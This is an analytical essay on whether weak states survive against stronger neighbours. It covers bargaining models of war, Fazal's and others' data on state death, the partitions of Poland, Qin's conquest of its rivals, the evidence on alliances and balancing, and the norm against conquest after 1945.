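Both models treat each side as a single decision-maker that weighs gains and costs correctly. Real leaders make mistakes, and many escape the costs of the wars they order. Fearon thought both problems were important in practice but set them aside to isolate the rational causes of war. A weak state that can inflict heavy losses on a strong one may still fail to deter its ruler if the losses fall on conscripts. Chance also matters. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

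The models also leave out norms and affection. A government may refuse to seize a neighbour's land because it thinks conquest is wrong, even when it would gain from it. Parents protect infants, who can neither fight nor work, because they care about the infants themselves. In the repeated choice, such affection would raise v without raising r, since a replacement would not provide what the strong side values. The models can take these motives as given, but they do not explain where the motives come from or whether they would last.

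Most importantly, the models include only two parties. An ally can lower the strong side's chance of winning or increase its losses, and a rival can make even a successful conquest too dangerous to attempt. A state that would almost certainly beat its neighbour one-on-one may have poor odds against that neighbour and two great powers.

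## How often have weak states been destroyed?

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer exist. Most of them disappeared before 1945. Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) reports that until then the world lost a state every three years on average, though it had only about a third as many states as now. With some 65 states, each faced a yearly risk of about half a percent, which adds up to close to an even chance of disappearing over 130 years.

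These figures cover strong and weak states together, so they do not show whether weak states died more often. The answer depends on how scholars measure power and which states they count.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of a state's strength is the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War data project. It averages a state's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. A state with 2% of each scores 0.02. In 1945 the United States scored about 0.38 and Costa Rica well under 0.001, a gap of several hundred to one, which is far larger than the differences in strength between healthy adults.

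The index measures size, so it overstates the power of populous but poor countries. China scored high in the nineteenth century but still lost two wars to Britain. The index also compares each state with the whole world, whereas the danger to a weak state usually comes from one or two neighbours.

### Fazal's study of state death

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. This includes annexations, long occupations and peaceful mergers, though she separates mergers from violent deaths by conquest or occupation. Anonymous study notes on the article (Knowt, *State Death in the International System*) report 50 deaths, 35 of them violent, among 202 states since 1816. A state that comes back after dying enters the data as a new case.

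Fazal's argument concerns buffer states, which lie between two rivals. In Bull's account of the balance of power, such a state should be fairly safe, because each rival would rather see it independent than in the other's hands. Fazal agrees that rivals have this preference but doubts that it protects the buffer. Each rival also fears that the other will seize the buffer first and gain a strategic advantage. Since neither can credibly promise not to, each may be safest seizing it early.

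She identified buffer states using an existing list of enduring rivalries, pairs of states that clash repeatedly. According to the notes, she drew lines between the outer borders of each pair and counted any state inside that zone as a buffer, unless an ocean separated the rivals. Belgium, Korea and Jordan were all buffers at some point.

She then used event history analysis, which estimates how various conditions change the risk of dying in a given year for a state that has survived so far. In the common form that the notes describe, the risk is

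h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁·buffer + b₂·after 1945 + b₃·alliance + b₄·log of power),

where h₀(t) is a baseline risk that all states share. Each b measures how strongly one condition raises or lowers that risk. The quantity exp(b₁), called a hazard ratio, is a buffer's risk divided by that of an otherwise similar state elsewhere.

Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, had 2.4 times the hazard of violent death of other states. If a state outside a rivalry had a 0.4% chance of violent death each year, a similar buffer would have a chance of nearly 1%. Over a century, those risks add up to 33% and 62%. The hazard was 94% lower after 1945 (a ratio of 0.06), which Fazal attributes largely to an American-backed norm against conquest. She calls the relationship between power and survival "tenuous" and found no statistically significant effect of power on violent death. The results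 held when she treated Cold War Europe as a buffer zone and when she excluded state deaths in the Second World War.

The buffer finding is solid as a description, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the race between rivals. A buffer by definition has two quarrelsome states close by, while the comparison group includes remote countries with no dangerous neighbour, so some of the extra risk may simply come from being near states that fight often. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) finds that involvement in a territorial dispute also reliably predicts state death. This fits the bargaining models, in which a weak state is in more danger when it holds something its neighbour wants.

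### Does power matter so little?

Fazal's result does not establish that power had no effect on survival, so it does not show that the Athenians at Melos were badly wrong. With only 35 violent state deaths, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

Weak states may also have advantages that hide the effect of their weakness. Many have little worth taking, lie far from any rivalry or have a protector. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has stayed independent, but no rival great power borders it and the United States dominates its region. Strong states also take risks that weak ones avoid. Germany and Japan lost control of their foreign policy for several years after the Allies occupied them in 1945. Controlling for alliances and location accounts for only some of these differences. Isolating the effect of weakness would require comparing a weak state and a strong one that were equally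 tempting to the same neighbour, and there are few such pairs.

Which states a list includes can also hide the effect of power. Suppose there are 100 strong states and 100 weak ones. Outsiders recognise all the strong states but only half the weak ones, and the list includes only recognised states. If 20% of recognised states and 90% of unrecognised ones die, then 20 strong states and 55 weak ones die. But on the list, both groups have a death rate of 20%, so power seems to make no difference.

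Fazal found that states in Latin America and the Middle East, where imperial powers kept embassies and consulates, died less often than the African and Asian states with which the same powers had signed only commercial treaties. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later took over all three. Many Indian rulers had taken such treaties as recognition of their statehood. Embassies may have protected states, or imperial powers may have opened them only where they had no plans of conquest. Either way, a list that includes only states with embassies will leave out many of the states in most danger.

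Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, uses a wider list than Fazal's, counting any state-like body that controls a populated territory, whether or not others recognise it, and still reports that strength is unrelated to death. This is evidence that Fazal's result is not due entirely to her list. But the deaths Lemke counts include Somalia's collapse in 1991 and, as the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch points out in a review, cases in which a rival group inside a country replaces its government. Because the finding covers all of these together, it is weaker evidence about conquest by a stronger neighbour. Gleditsch also notes that defeat in war raises the risk of death in Lemke's data, so strength may still matter where it decides who wins.

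### How three rivals shared Poland

Poland ceased to exist before Fazal's statistics begin, but she uses it as her main example of a buffer state. It lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. In 1772 it was one of the largest countries in Europe and had far more people than Prussia, but its army had fewer than 20,000 men, while Prussia's had well over 100,000. A single deputy could block its parliament, and Russia had helped put its king on the throne.

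The first partition of Poland grew out of Russia's war against the Ottoman Empire. Russia was winning, and Austria was alarmed at how much land Russia might take on the Danube. Frederick II of Prussia pressed for a settlement in which all three powers would take land from Poland instead. Russia could then limit its demands on the Ottomans, Austria would receive compensation, and Prussia would gain the territory that separated its two main provinces. In 1772 the three powers took nearly a third of Poland's land without having to fight one another.

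The two-sided bargaining model cannot represent this outcome. The three powers had a great deal to lose by fighting one another and very little by taking Polish land, so taking it was the safest way to settle their differences. It also let them avoid the problem of trust that Fazal describes. A promise to leave Poland alone would have had to hold for decades, with each power worrying that the others would break it. Once each had troops in its own share, none of them had to rely on such a promise for the land they had already taken.

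Poland then tried to strengthen itself. It signed an alliance with Prussia in 1790, and in 1791 it adopted a constitution that ended the single deputy's veto. Russia invaded the next year. Prussia refused to help its ally and joined Russia in a second partition in 1793. After a Polish uprising failed in 1794, the three powers divided what was left in 1795. The reforms had given Russia a reason to attack before they could take effect, and the alliance failed because Prussia could gain more by joining the conquest than by preventing it.

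The other great powers met the partitions of Poland with resignation at the time. By the mid-nineteenth century, leading jurists treated the partitions as a classic case of illegal conquest, according to Goettlich (2025) in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*. Poland became independent again in 1918, after all three empires that had divided it had collapsed.

### The states missing from the lists

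The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)*, the standard list of states, begins in 1816. To qualify before 1920, a state needed at least 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, so China and Japan enter only in 1860. Fazal used this list for her article. For her book, she kept the population threshold but relaxed the diplomatic requirement. She explains in *State Membership in the International System* that a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France was enough. She searched archives in both countries for such treaties.

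Butcher and Griffiths (2025) go much further in *Before Colonization*, concluding that the world had more states in 1825 than it has today. Their data set, described in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (2020), includes any political entity with at least 10,000 people, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that the relevant outsiders either acknowledged or did not contest. The Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization* puts their total for 1820 at about 219 states, compared with 23 on the standard list.

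| List | Main rule for early states | States counted |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War Project | 500,000 people, and missions from Britain and France | 23 in 1820 |
| Fazal, book | 500,000 people, and a treaty with Britain or France | More than the standard list, many with earlier starting dates |
| Butcher and Griffiths, version 1 | 100,000 people | 363 between 1816 and 2011 |
| Butcher and Griffiths, version 2 | 10,000 people | 482 between 1816 and 2016 |

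The two lists converge around the First World War, mainly because most of the states found only on the longer list had disappeared by then. Butcher suggests in Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* (2025) that their disappearance may have been the largest extinction of states in history. He notes that most quantitative studies of the nineteenth century cover only about a tenth of the states that existed.

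According to the codebook's dates, all 120 entries that version 2 added came to an end, all but two of them before the First World War. Their absence from earlier lists shows survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk mainly from those who escaped it. The figures don't mean that every small state died, because a state that survived would usually have gained recognition and already been on the earlier lists.

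European empires did not destroy all of these states. Seventeen of them were small German or Italian states, most of which disappeared as Germany unified. In southern Africa, the Ndwandwe kingdom broke up the Mthetwa and then fell to the Zulu. Ethiopia, which defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, conquered several smaller neighbours, including Gomma and Gera.

The lower threshold brings in many states that ruled through vassals, had vague borders and shared authority with one another, so it is often hard to say when one began or ended. A prince who had long paid tribute to a neighbour and then started paying it to Britain may have lost less than the word "death" suggests. But even this list leaves out peoples without a central government, and it starts too late to include the Aztec and Inca empires, which Spain destroyed in the sixteenth century. No reasonable threshold brings the number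 of states in 1820 down to 23.

### When the gap opened

If power mattered, weak states outside Europe should have died mostly after the gap in power became wide. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J.C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African powers before the late eighteenth century. They came in small numbers, held mainly islands and ports, and often depended on the goodwill of local rulers. The Mughal Empire defeated the English East India Company in a war that ended in 1690 and made it pay compensation and ask for pardon. In the Americas, the Spanish conquests owed much to disease and local allies.

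European armies gained a large advantage in the nineteenth century from steamships, railways and faster-firing guns. Of the 120 added entries, 56 ended between 1880 and 1911. The timing suggests that the gap in power mattered a great deal, even though differences in power among recognised states predict little. But it doesn't prove this, because competition for colonies also became fiercer in those decades. Governments often seized land to keep a rival from getting it, so Fazal's argument about buffer states applied to whole continents. Still, they could seize land so quickly only because the people living there could no longer make conquest very difficult.

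Goettlich finds that between 1815 and 1914 European states subjugated non-Europeans with great violence but never conquered land from one another's established colonies. Portugal, a weak state by then, kept large African territories next to British ones. Goettlich credits a body of law and custom that applied only among states that considered themselves "civilised". Fear of a wider European war probably helped too. The restraint had limits. Britain forced Portugal in 1890 to give up its claim to the land between Angola and Mozambique, and in 1898 the United States took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain. Still, a weak European state's colonies were much safer than an independent African kingdom of similar strength, so belonging to the "civilised" group gave protection that strength alone does not explain.

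### What the dead states lost

Fazal's definition of state death comes closest to the loss of self-rule. It leaves out states that lost land but kept control of their foreign policy, and it includes some that lost that control while their borders stayed the same.

| Case | Legal existence | Intact territory | Self-rule | Safety and welfare of the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1772 | Kept | Lost nearly a third | Reduced by Russian influence | Most lived on, many under new rulers |
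| Poland, 1795 | Lost until 1918 | Lost | Lost | Most lived on, after Russian troops had killed thousands of civilians near Warsaw in 1794 |
| Siam, 1893–1909 | Kept | Lost large outlying areas to France and Britain | Mostly kept | Most people in the core escaped foreign rule |
| Benin, 1897 | Lost | Lost | Lost | British troops burned the capital |
| Dominican Republic, 1916–1924 | Kept in form | Kept | Lost to an American military government | Most lived on under occupation, with guerrilla war in the east |

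Siam is an exception to the buffer finding because it lay between British and French colonies and survived, though it had to cede land. The Dominican case fits the finding's logic even though an ocean separated the rivals, because the United States feared that Germany would gain a foothold in the Caribbean.

Of the things states lose, legal existence is also the one they most often regain. Fazal reports that about half of the states violently destroyed since 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance to the conqueror was an important predictor of their return. Korea, Cambodia and Fiji regained independence after colonial rule, while the kingdom of Benin is now part of Nigeria. Many other kingdoms partly survived the loss of independence because colonial governments ruled through the kingdoms' institutions.

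These counts don't measure what happened to the people. Lübeck, a German trading city, and Benin each appear among the 120 entries as one state that ended. Lübeck joined a German federation in 1866 and still ran most of its own affairs until 1937. In 1897 British troops looted Benin's palace and sent its king into exile, and Britain allowed a successor to take the throne only in 1914, under colonial rule. The codebook records whether killing accompanied a state's end, but only as yes or no. It has no measure for a loss like that of the Herero in what is now Namibia, most of whom died between 1904 and 1908 when German forces shot them, drove them into the desert and put survivors in camps.

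## Do other states combine to protect the weak?

In January 1904, at the start of the Herero war against Germany, the Herero leader Samuel Maharero wrote to Hendrik Witbooi, who led a neighbouring Nama people, urging him to join the fight. The man who was supposed to pass on the letter gave it to the Germans. Witbooi's men helped the Germans that summer and turned on them only in October, after the Herero had lost. Germany then defeated the Nama too.

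Maharero was trying to form the kind of confederacy that Hobbes thought lets the weak defeat the strong. Scholars of international relations say that a state balances when it arms or allies against the stronger side, and bandwagons when it joins that side. If states usually balance, a weak state does not have to match its neighbour's strength, because others who fear the same neighbour will make up the difference.

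### How a coalition forms and how it fails

For a coalition to work, several states have to see the same threat, find allies, share the burden of resisting it and stay together until it has passed.

In the bargaining model, if the strong side has a 90% chance of winning and war would cost it 5% of the prize, the weak state can keep at most 15% of the prize. If allies would cut that chance to 50% and raise the cost to 20%, the weak state could keep up to 70%. But if the strong side thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the allies will fight, the weak state could keep at most about 29%.

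States may fail to see a threat in time. A power that takes land gradually may not alarm anyone until late, and when several states are expanding at once, it is hard to tell which is most dangerous.

Sharing the burden of resistance is difficult even when every state sees the threat. Suppose three neighbours would each lose 10 if a strong state came to dominate them. Any two can stop it, but each state that fights loses 4. If the other two are fighting, the third avoids that loss by staying out. If neither of the others will fight, it also does best to stay out, since fighting alone would add a loss of 4 without preventing domination. It gains by fighting only when exactly one other does. So two of them may stop the strong state, or all three may stay out, depending on what each expects the others to do.

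Political scientists call it buck-passing when a state leaves the fighting to others. Christensen and Snyder argue in *Chain gangs and passed bucks* (1990) that leaders do this more readily when they think defence is easier than attack, because they expect the victim to hold out. Christensen and Snyder use this argument to explain the slow response to Hitler in the 1930s.

The strong state can also buy off members of the coalition. If that state has 40% of all military power and six others have 10% each, the six lead by 60 to 40. If one of the six stays neutral, the lead narrows to 50 to 40, and if one changes sides, the two sides are equal at 50 each.

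Conquest may be too fast for other states to combine against it, as when German troops took Denmark within hours in April 1940. Forming a coalition can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Benson and Smith (2021) point out that few things shift power as much as a new alliance, so a state that sees one coming may go to war to block it.

### Do states join against a threat or with it?

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the American political scientist Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He found that states more often joined together against a threatening power than allied with it. Walt argued that states respond to threat, which depends on a power's distance, ability to attack and apparent intentions as well as its strength. This would explain why western Europe allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, which was weaker but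 much closer.

Walt's argument is less reassuring for the weakest states. According to Wikisum's notes on *The Origins of Alliances*, he thought bandwagoning more likely when no allies are available or a war is already under way. A small state facing a sudden attack may well be in that position. If it bandwagons, it has to trust the stronger side not to turn on it later, whereas members of a balancing alliance have their own safety as a reason to keep their word.

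States may also join the stronger side for gain, as Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994). After Germany took the border regions of Czechoslovakia in 1938, Poland and Hungary each took some Czechoslovak territory. Germany invaded Poland less than a year later.

The historian Paul Schroeder found much less balancing in European history than Waltz's theory suggests. During the Napoleonic wars, many states tried to stay neutral or joined France. Bavaria fought on Napoleon's side from 1805 and gained land and a royal crown, but most of the roughly 30,000 soldiers it sent with him to Russia died. It changed sides in October 1813, days before his defeat at Leipzig, and so survived.

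In *History vs. Neo-realism*, an exchange with Schroeder, Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman welcomed his history but disputed how much it damages Waltz's school. Christensen and Snyder note that Waltz's theory is about the system as a whole, in which balances of power keep forming, not about what each state does. Schroeder and Waltz could therefore both be right about Napoleon, since many weak states hid from him or helped him, but a coalition eventually defeated him. However, a balance may form too late to protect a particular weak state.

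### Balanced and dominated systems

Most theories of balancing come from modern European history. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested them on other systems, including the ancient Middle East, Greece and Persia, ancient India, China, Rome, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They asked whether states usually combine against one that threatens to dominate the rest, and whether this prevents domination.

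A book summarised by Oxford University Press (2019) surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. It finds that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and that Europe was unusual because no single state dominated it. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* summarises a review of four books on the subject by the political scientist Daniel Nexon, who concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory.

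In the case of Assyria, some states combined against the stronger power and others sided with it. In 853 BC about a dozen kings, led by the rulers of Damascus and Hamath, fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria and halted its advance for some years. The coalition later broke up. When Damascus and Israel attacked Judah in the 730s BC, Judah's king paid Assyria to help him. Assyria destroyed Damascus and then Israel, while Judah survived as a vassal that owed tribute.

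These counts describe the strongest states in each system, so they do not measure how safe the weak ones were. Poland disappeared from a balanced system, while Judah survived longer than its neighbours in a system that Assyria dominated.

### How Qin conquered six rivals

For more than three centuries, states in ancient China behaved much as Waltz would expect. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each rose and then declined because of opposing alliances, overexpansion or quarrels at home. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) explains how Qin, a weaker state on the western edge, then conquered all the others by 221 BC.

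From 356 BC, Qin's rulers replaced nobles with officials chosen for ability and extended their control down to individual households. They gave land to registered men, taxed almost everything above subsistence and conscripted soldiers. Between 656 and 357 BC, Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51.

Other states responded to Qin's 51 wars with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. Until 288 BC, Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin, and Qin encouraged the others to combine against Qi. An alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC. By the time Qin was clearly the main threat, most of its rivals were badly weakened.

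The six other major states also kept attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. Zhao had built a strong cavalry but used it to take land from weaker neighbours. When Qin was preparing to invade Chu in 279 BC, Zhao agreed to a peace that protected Qin's rear. Qin attacked Zhao 17 years later.

Qin was also good at bribery and deceit. In 312 BC it promised Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about a third of a mile) for ending an alliance with Qi. Chu ended the alliance, but Qin gave it only six *li*. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin, so Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

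By 257 BC, Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that even the other six states combined could no longer match it. An alliance still drove Qin's army back in 247 BC, which suggests that good command could make up for some of the difference in strength. Qin had killed large numbers of defeated soldiers to keep its rivals from recovering. From 236 BC it switched from seizing territory gradually to conquering quickly, and it used bribes to keep the remaining states from uniting. It conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC.

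Each step in forming a coalition against Qin failed. But balancing had worked for generations before Qin's rise, under the same anarchy, so neither success nor failure was inevitable. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, but the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire, and the old states were not permanently restored.

### Europe and the leading sea power

Hui thinks Europe escaped a conquest like Qin's partly because the attackers were weak, not only because its coalitions were better. France and the Habsburgs paid for their wars with loans and the sale of public offices, and fought them with expensive mercenaries who mutinied when their wages stopped. Their wars often ended with little changed. This explanation is partly circular, since it is easier to tell which reforms strengthen a state once it has won. But it is a reason not to credit coalitions with restraint that came from the attackers' weakness.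 Hui also notes that even in Europe, small political units without recognised sovereignty faced destruction.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied coalitions over the past five centuries. Great powers often combined against Europe's leading land power, but much less often against the world's leading sea power. The more concentrated sea power was, the fewer and smaller the opposing coalitions were. States were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it.

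Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking land from other great powers. They may still take land from weak states, as Britain did when it was the leading sea power and conquered much of India and Africa. Other great powers had little reason to combine against Britain on behalf of Benin or Punjab, because those conquests did not threaten their own homelands.

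### The United States after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States without an equal. *Unrest Assured* (2011), an article on the debate that followed, reports that Waltz expected other great powers to emerge soon and restore the balance.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance would be lasting and peaceful. The American lead was so large that no likely coalition could match it, and trying would only hurt the states that tried. Geography also discouraged a challenge, because potential challengers such as China, Russia and Japan are close to one another, and any of them that armed heavily would alarm its neighbours before it threatened the United States. He thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

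Walt's theory and Levy and Thompson's offer other explanations, since the United States was also far away and showed no interest in conquering other great powers. The difference matters for weak states because only Wohlforth's argument implies that states would fail to combine even against a leader that threatened them, if its lead were large enough. The United States had all these features at once, so its case cannot show which one mattered most.

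Critics replied that there had been more balancing than Wohlforth acknowledged. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne argued that the absence of a new rival does not prove that no state was trying to become one. He pointed to "leash-slipping", in which states build up their own power so that they can act without American help. Others described "soft balancing", the use of diplomacy and other non-military means to restrain the United States. Kaufman and colleagues report that sceptics considered this ordinary diplomatic friction.

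In 2003 France, Germany and Russia opposed the American invasion of Iraq at the United Nations, but none of them sent troops to defend Iraq. Whether or not their opposition counts as balancing, it didn't stop the invasion.

The debate has since turned to China. A critic of Wohlforth in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) argues that China is already as much as the United States can handle, and that any real counterbalancing means the world no longer has a single dominant power. If that is right, Wohlforth was wrong to expect the American lead to last for many decades. But the critic's view fits his claim that states start to balance when they have some chance of success.

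### Do defence pacts deter attack?

A defence pact is a treaty in which states promise to fight for one another if attacked. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argued that a possible attacker learns from such a promise who is likely to intervene. She found that a defence pact makes other states less likely to start a militarised dispute with its members, meaning a threat, show or use of force.

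Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers disagreed in *Do Alliances Really Deter* (2015). They compared how often states were in conflict before and after an alliance formed, using ten-year periods in which the alliance began in the fifth year. They concluded that alliances do not prevent war and may provoke it. Leeds and Johnson replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017) that their own finding holds under many of these changes in method.

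The main difficulty is that states in danger are more likely to seek a pact. Suppose there are 100 states in danger and 100 safe ones, and a pact halves the risk of attack for any state that has one:

| | With a pact | Without a pact |
|---|---|---|
| States in danger | 80 states, 10% attacked | 20 states, 20% attacked |
| Safe states | 20 states, 1% attacked | 80 states, 2% attacked |
| All states | 8.2% attacked | 5.6% attacked |

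Overall, states with pacts suffer more attacks, even though each is safer than it would be without one. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because governments prefer to make promises they do not expect to have to keep. Comparing the same state before and after it signs controls for lasting differences between states, but not for a danger that was already growing before it signed.

*When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* re-analyses the data from both sides of the debate. It finds signs that alliances deter when the states involved have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when they have none. This may be because a pact against a known enemy adds strength without revealing any new hostility.

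On balance, a defence pact probably makes an attack on a weak state with an established enemy less likely, though the size of the effect is uncertain. If the pact fails to prevent a war, it can also draw more states into the fighting. Leeds expects NATO membership would make future attacks on Ukraine less likely, but would put more pressure on the allies to fight if an attack came.

### When can a coalition replace strength?

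In 1839 the European great powers promised to respect Belgium's neutrality. Germany invaded in August 1914, and Britain declared war the same day, partly because it did not want a rival to control the coast across the Channel. The Allies restored Belgium's independence in 1918, but by then Germany had occupied nearly all of the country for four years, and its troops had killed about 6,000 civilians in the first months.

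Britain had its own reason to fear a German victory, and France and Russia were already fighting. The states around Qin were in danger too, but they often expected to gain more by taking land from one another. A coalition can make up for a weak state's lack of strength if its members together can still beat the aggressor and each trusts that enough of the others will fight. They must also prefer the weak state's independence to a share of its land, and either act before it falls or be willing to fight until they have freed it.

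These conditions are harder for states to meet than for the people in Hobbes's argument. A few conspirators can kill the strongest man in one night, which ends the threat he posed. A coalition of states usually has to defeat an army over months or years, which gives its members time to change their minds and the stronger side time to bribe them.

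## Did a rule against conquest protect weak states after 1945?

A coalition is easier to hold together when its members already agree on who is in the wrong. Eighteenth-century rulers did not agree that conquest was wrong. Frederick II of Prussia invaded the Austrian province of Silesia in 1740 and gained title to it by treaty in 1742. As O'Mahoney notes in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (2024), the Austrian ruler Maria Theresa treated the transfer as a fact. She went to war again to win Silesia back, and expected other rulers to accept the result if she succeeded. When Israel captured land from Egypt, Syria and Jordan in 1967, other governments denied that its victory gave it any right to the land.

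Between those two wars, governments adopted the territorial integrity norm, the rule that states may not change borders by force. This rule could help a weak state more than an ally would, because it is supposed to apply even when no great power has a stake in the outcome.

### From the League to the United Nations

Members of the League of Nations promised in its Covenant (1919) to respect and defend one another's territory. They could still go to war, but they agreed to try arbitration or the League's council first and then wait three months. US President Woodrow Wilson had asked for guarantees to "great and small states alike". Fazal points out that Wilson did not extend this to the Egyptians or the Indians, and that the United States had by then finished its own conquests and had no clear wish for more land.

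In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as a way of settling disputes, but they set up nothing to enforce the promise. Japan signed the pact, then seized Manchuria from China in 1931. The American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, replied in 1932 that the United States would not recognise the seizure. Goettlich notes that Stimson originally meant to protect the Open Door Policy, which gave foreign powers equal access to trade in China. Japan stayed in Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

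Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter (1945) forbids threatening or using force against any state's territory or independence. A state may still defend itself, and the Security Council may authorise force. But each of the council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so the council cannot act against any of them.

### The case for the norm

The political scientist Mark Zacher gave the norm its name in a 2001 article. He found that between 1951 and 2000, 27% of territorial conflicts ended with land changing hands, compared with 67% to 90% in earlier half-centuries. O'Mahoney sets this beside other scholars' findings on how war has changed:

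| Practice | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Peace accords that restored the pre-war border after one side had captured land | Under 5% before 1919 | Over 90% after 1970 |
| Wars that began with a declaration of war | About 65% in the nineteenth century | 9% after 1945 |
| Wars that ended with a peace treaty | Over 70% before 1950 | 15% after 1950 |

The law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact was the turning point. Under the older law, a conqueror became the legal owner of what it took, and neutral states had to treat both sides alike. Once the pact outlawed war, outsiders could refuse to recognise a conquest and could punish the aggressor with sanctions. Hathaway and Shapiro found that nearly all the land transfers between 1929 and 1949 that other states refused to recognise were later reversed.

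The Allied armies that defeated Germany, Italy and Japan deserve much of the credit for that. But their victory does not explain why the winners gave so much of the land back. Hathaway and Shapiro also say that victims of attack stopped taking land beyond their old borders when they won. The Soviet Union is a large exception. After Germany attacked it in 1941, it took the German city of Königsberg, which Russia still holds.

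Fazal, who found far fewer violent state deaths after 1945, thinks the norm against conquest rests mainly on self-interest. Some governments have no territorial ambitions, some powerful ones want to avoid the wars that land disputes cause, and others fear punishment. Weak states have their own reasons to support the norm. Colonial powers drew most of Africa's borders, so any general right to correct them would put nearly every African state at risk. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Kenya's ambassador told the Security Council that African states had agreed to "settle for the borders that we inherited".

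Secure borders have not always made people safer. Fazal cites Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, who did not need a strong army to defend his frontiers and could concentrate on enriching himself. Neighbours also harmed weak states without conquering them, as South Africa did when it intervened in Angola's civil war in the 1980s.

### Smaller seizures

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, disputes much of this evidence. When he applied the same coding rules to every period, land changed hands in 59% of conflicts after 1950, so the decline was much smaller than Zacher had reported. The share also depends on how many conflicts a scholar counts. If 8 of 10 conflicts move a border in one period and 8 of 30 do in the next, the share falls from 80% to 27%, although states lost land just as often.

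Altman found that attempts to conquer whole states had nearly vanished, but attempts to take small pieces of territory remained common. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often used a fait accompli, a quick, limited seizure in the hope that the victim will not fight to reverse it.

The size of a seizure affects whether the victim will fight. Suppose a state loses land worth a. If it fights, it has a chance q of recovering the land and suffers losses worth c. It gains by fighting only if q × a is greater than c, so an attacker can safely take anything worth less than c/q. If the victim has a 40% chance of success and its losses from fighting would equal 2% of the country's value, it will accept the loss of up to 5%. Allies who raised its chance to 80% would lower that limit to 2.5%. Even without allies, the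 limit would fall to 2.5% if the victim believed that giving in would invite a second seizure of the same size, because it would then have twice as much at stake.

If the victim is very weak, q is close to zero, and its resistance would not stop a neighbour from taking everything. Since 1945 strong states have seldom taken everything, so something besides the victim's strength has held them back.

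States have also more often tried to seize territory without inhabitants or a garrison. Before 1980, 28% of the territories they tried to seize had no inhabitants and 31% had no garrison. After 1980, both figures were 60%. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) describes Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, which covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. The book traces many of them to concerns about image, domestic politics and ambitious officers, and argues that miscalculated seizures have started many of the wars since 1945. In 1982 Argentina's military government took the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines. It did not expect Britain to fight, but Britain did, and about 900 people died.

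Altman concludes that states avoid aggression likely to cause a war but have no general objection to taking land. In his view, conquest became less common because war declined, rather than the reverse.

O'Mahoney accepts most of Altman's data but explains it differently. He argues that war lost its legitimacy as a way to gain rights, so states now choose actions that look less like war and describe them as something else. When India took Goa from Portugal in 1961, it presented the invasion as the end of colonial rule, and most states soon accepted the result. Argentina used the same argument about the Falklands without success. Fear of war alone would not explain why governments care so much about what they call their actions, or why others withhold recognition for decades after the fighting ends. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and only Turkey recognizes the state later declared in the north,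 which cannot trade directly with the European Union. Non-recognition has made the conquest less valuable, but Turkish troops are still there.

### Which states did the rule cover?

Goettlich argues, contrary to the common view, that there was some restraint on conquest before the twentieth century, because shared legal ideas kept European empires out of one another's colonies. But two of his cases suggest that power still mattered a great deal. In 1898 a small French expedition occupied Fashoda, on the upper Nile, before a British-led army arrived. Both governments made elaborate legal arguments, but Britain, which was much stronger there, refused to negotiate until the French left, and they did. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh. Britain, which controlled Afghanistan's foreign relations, came close to war with Russia, but a joint commission settled the border. Russia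 kept Panjdeh and gave up another piece of land. These legal ideas helped keep peace between the two empires, but the Afghans had little say in the outcome.

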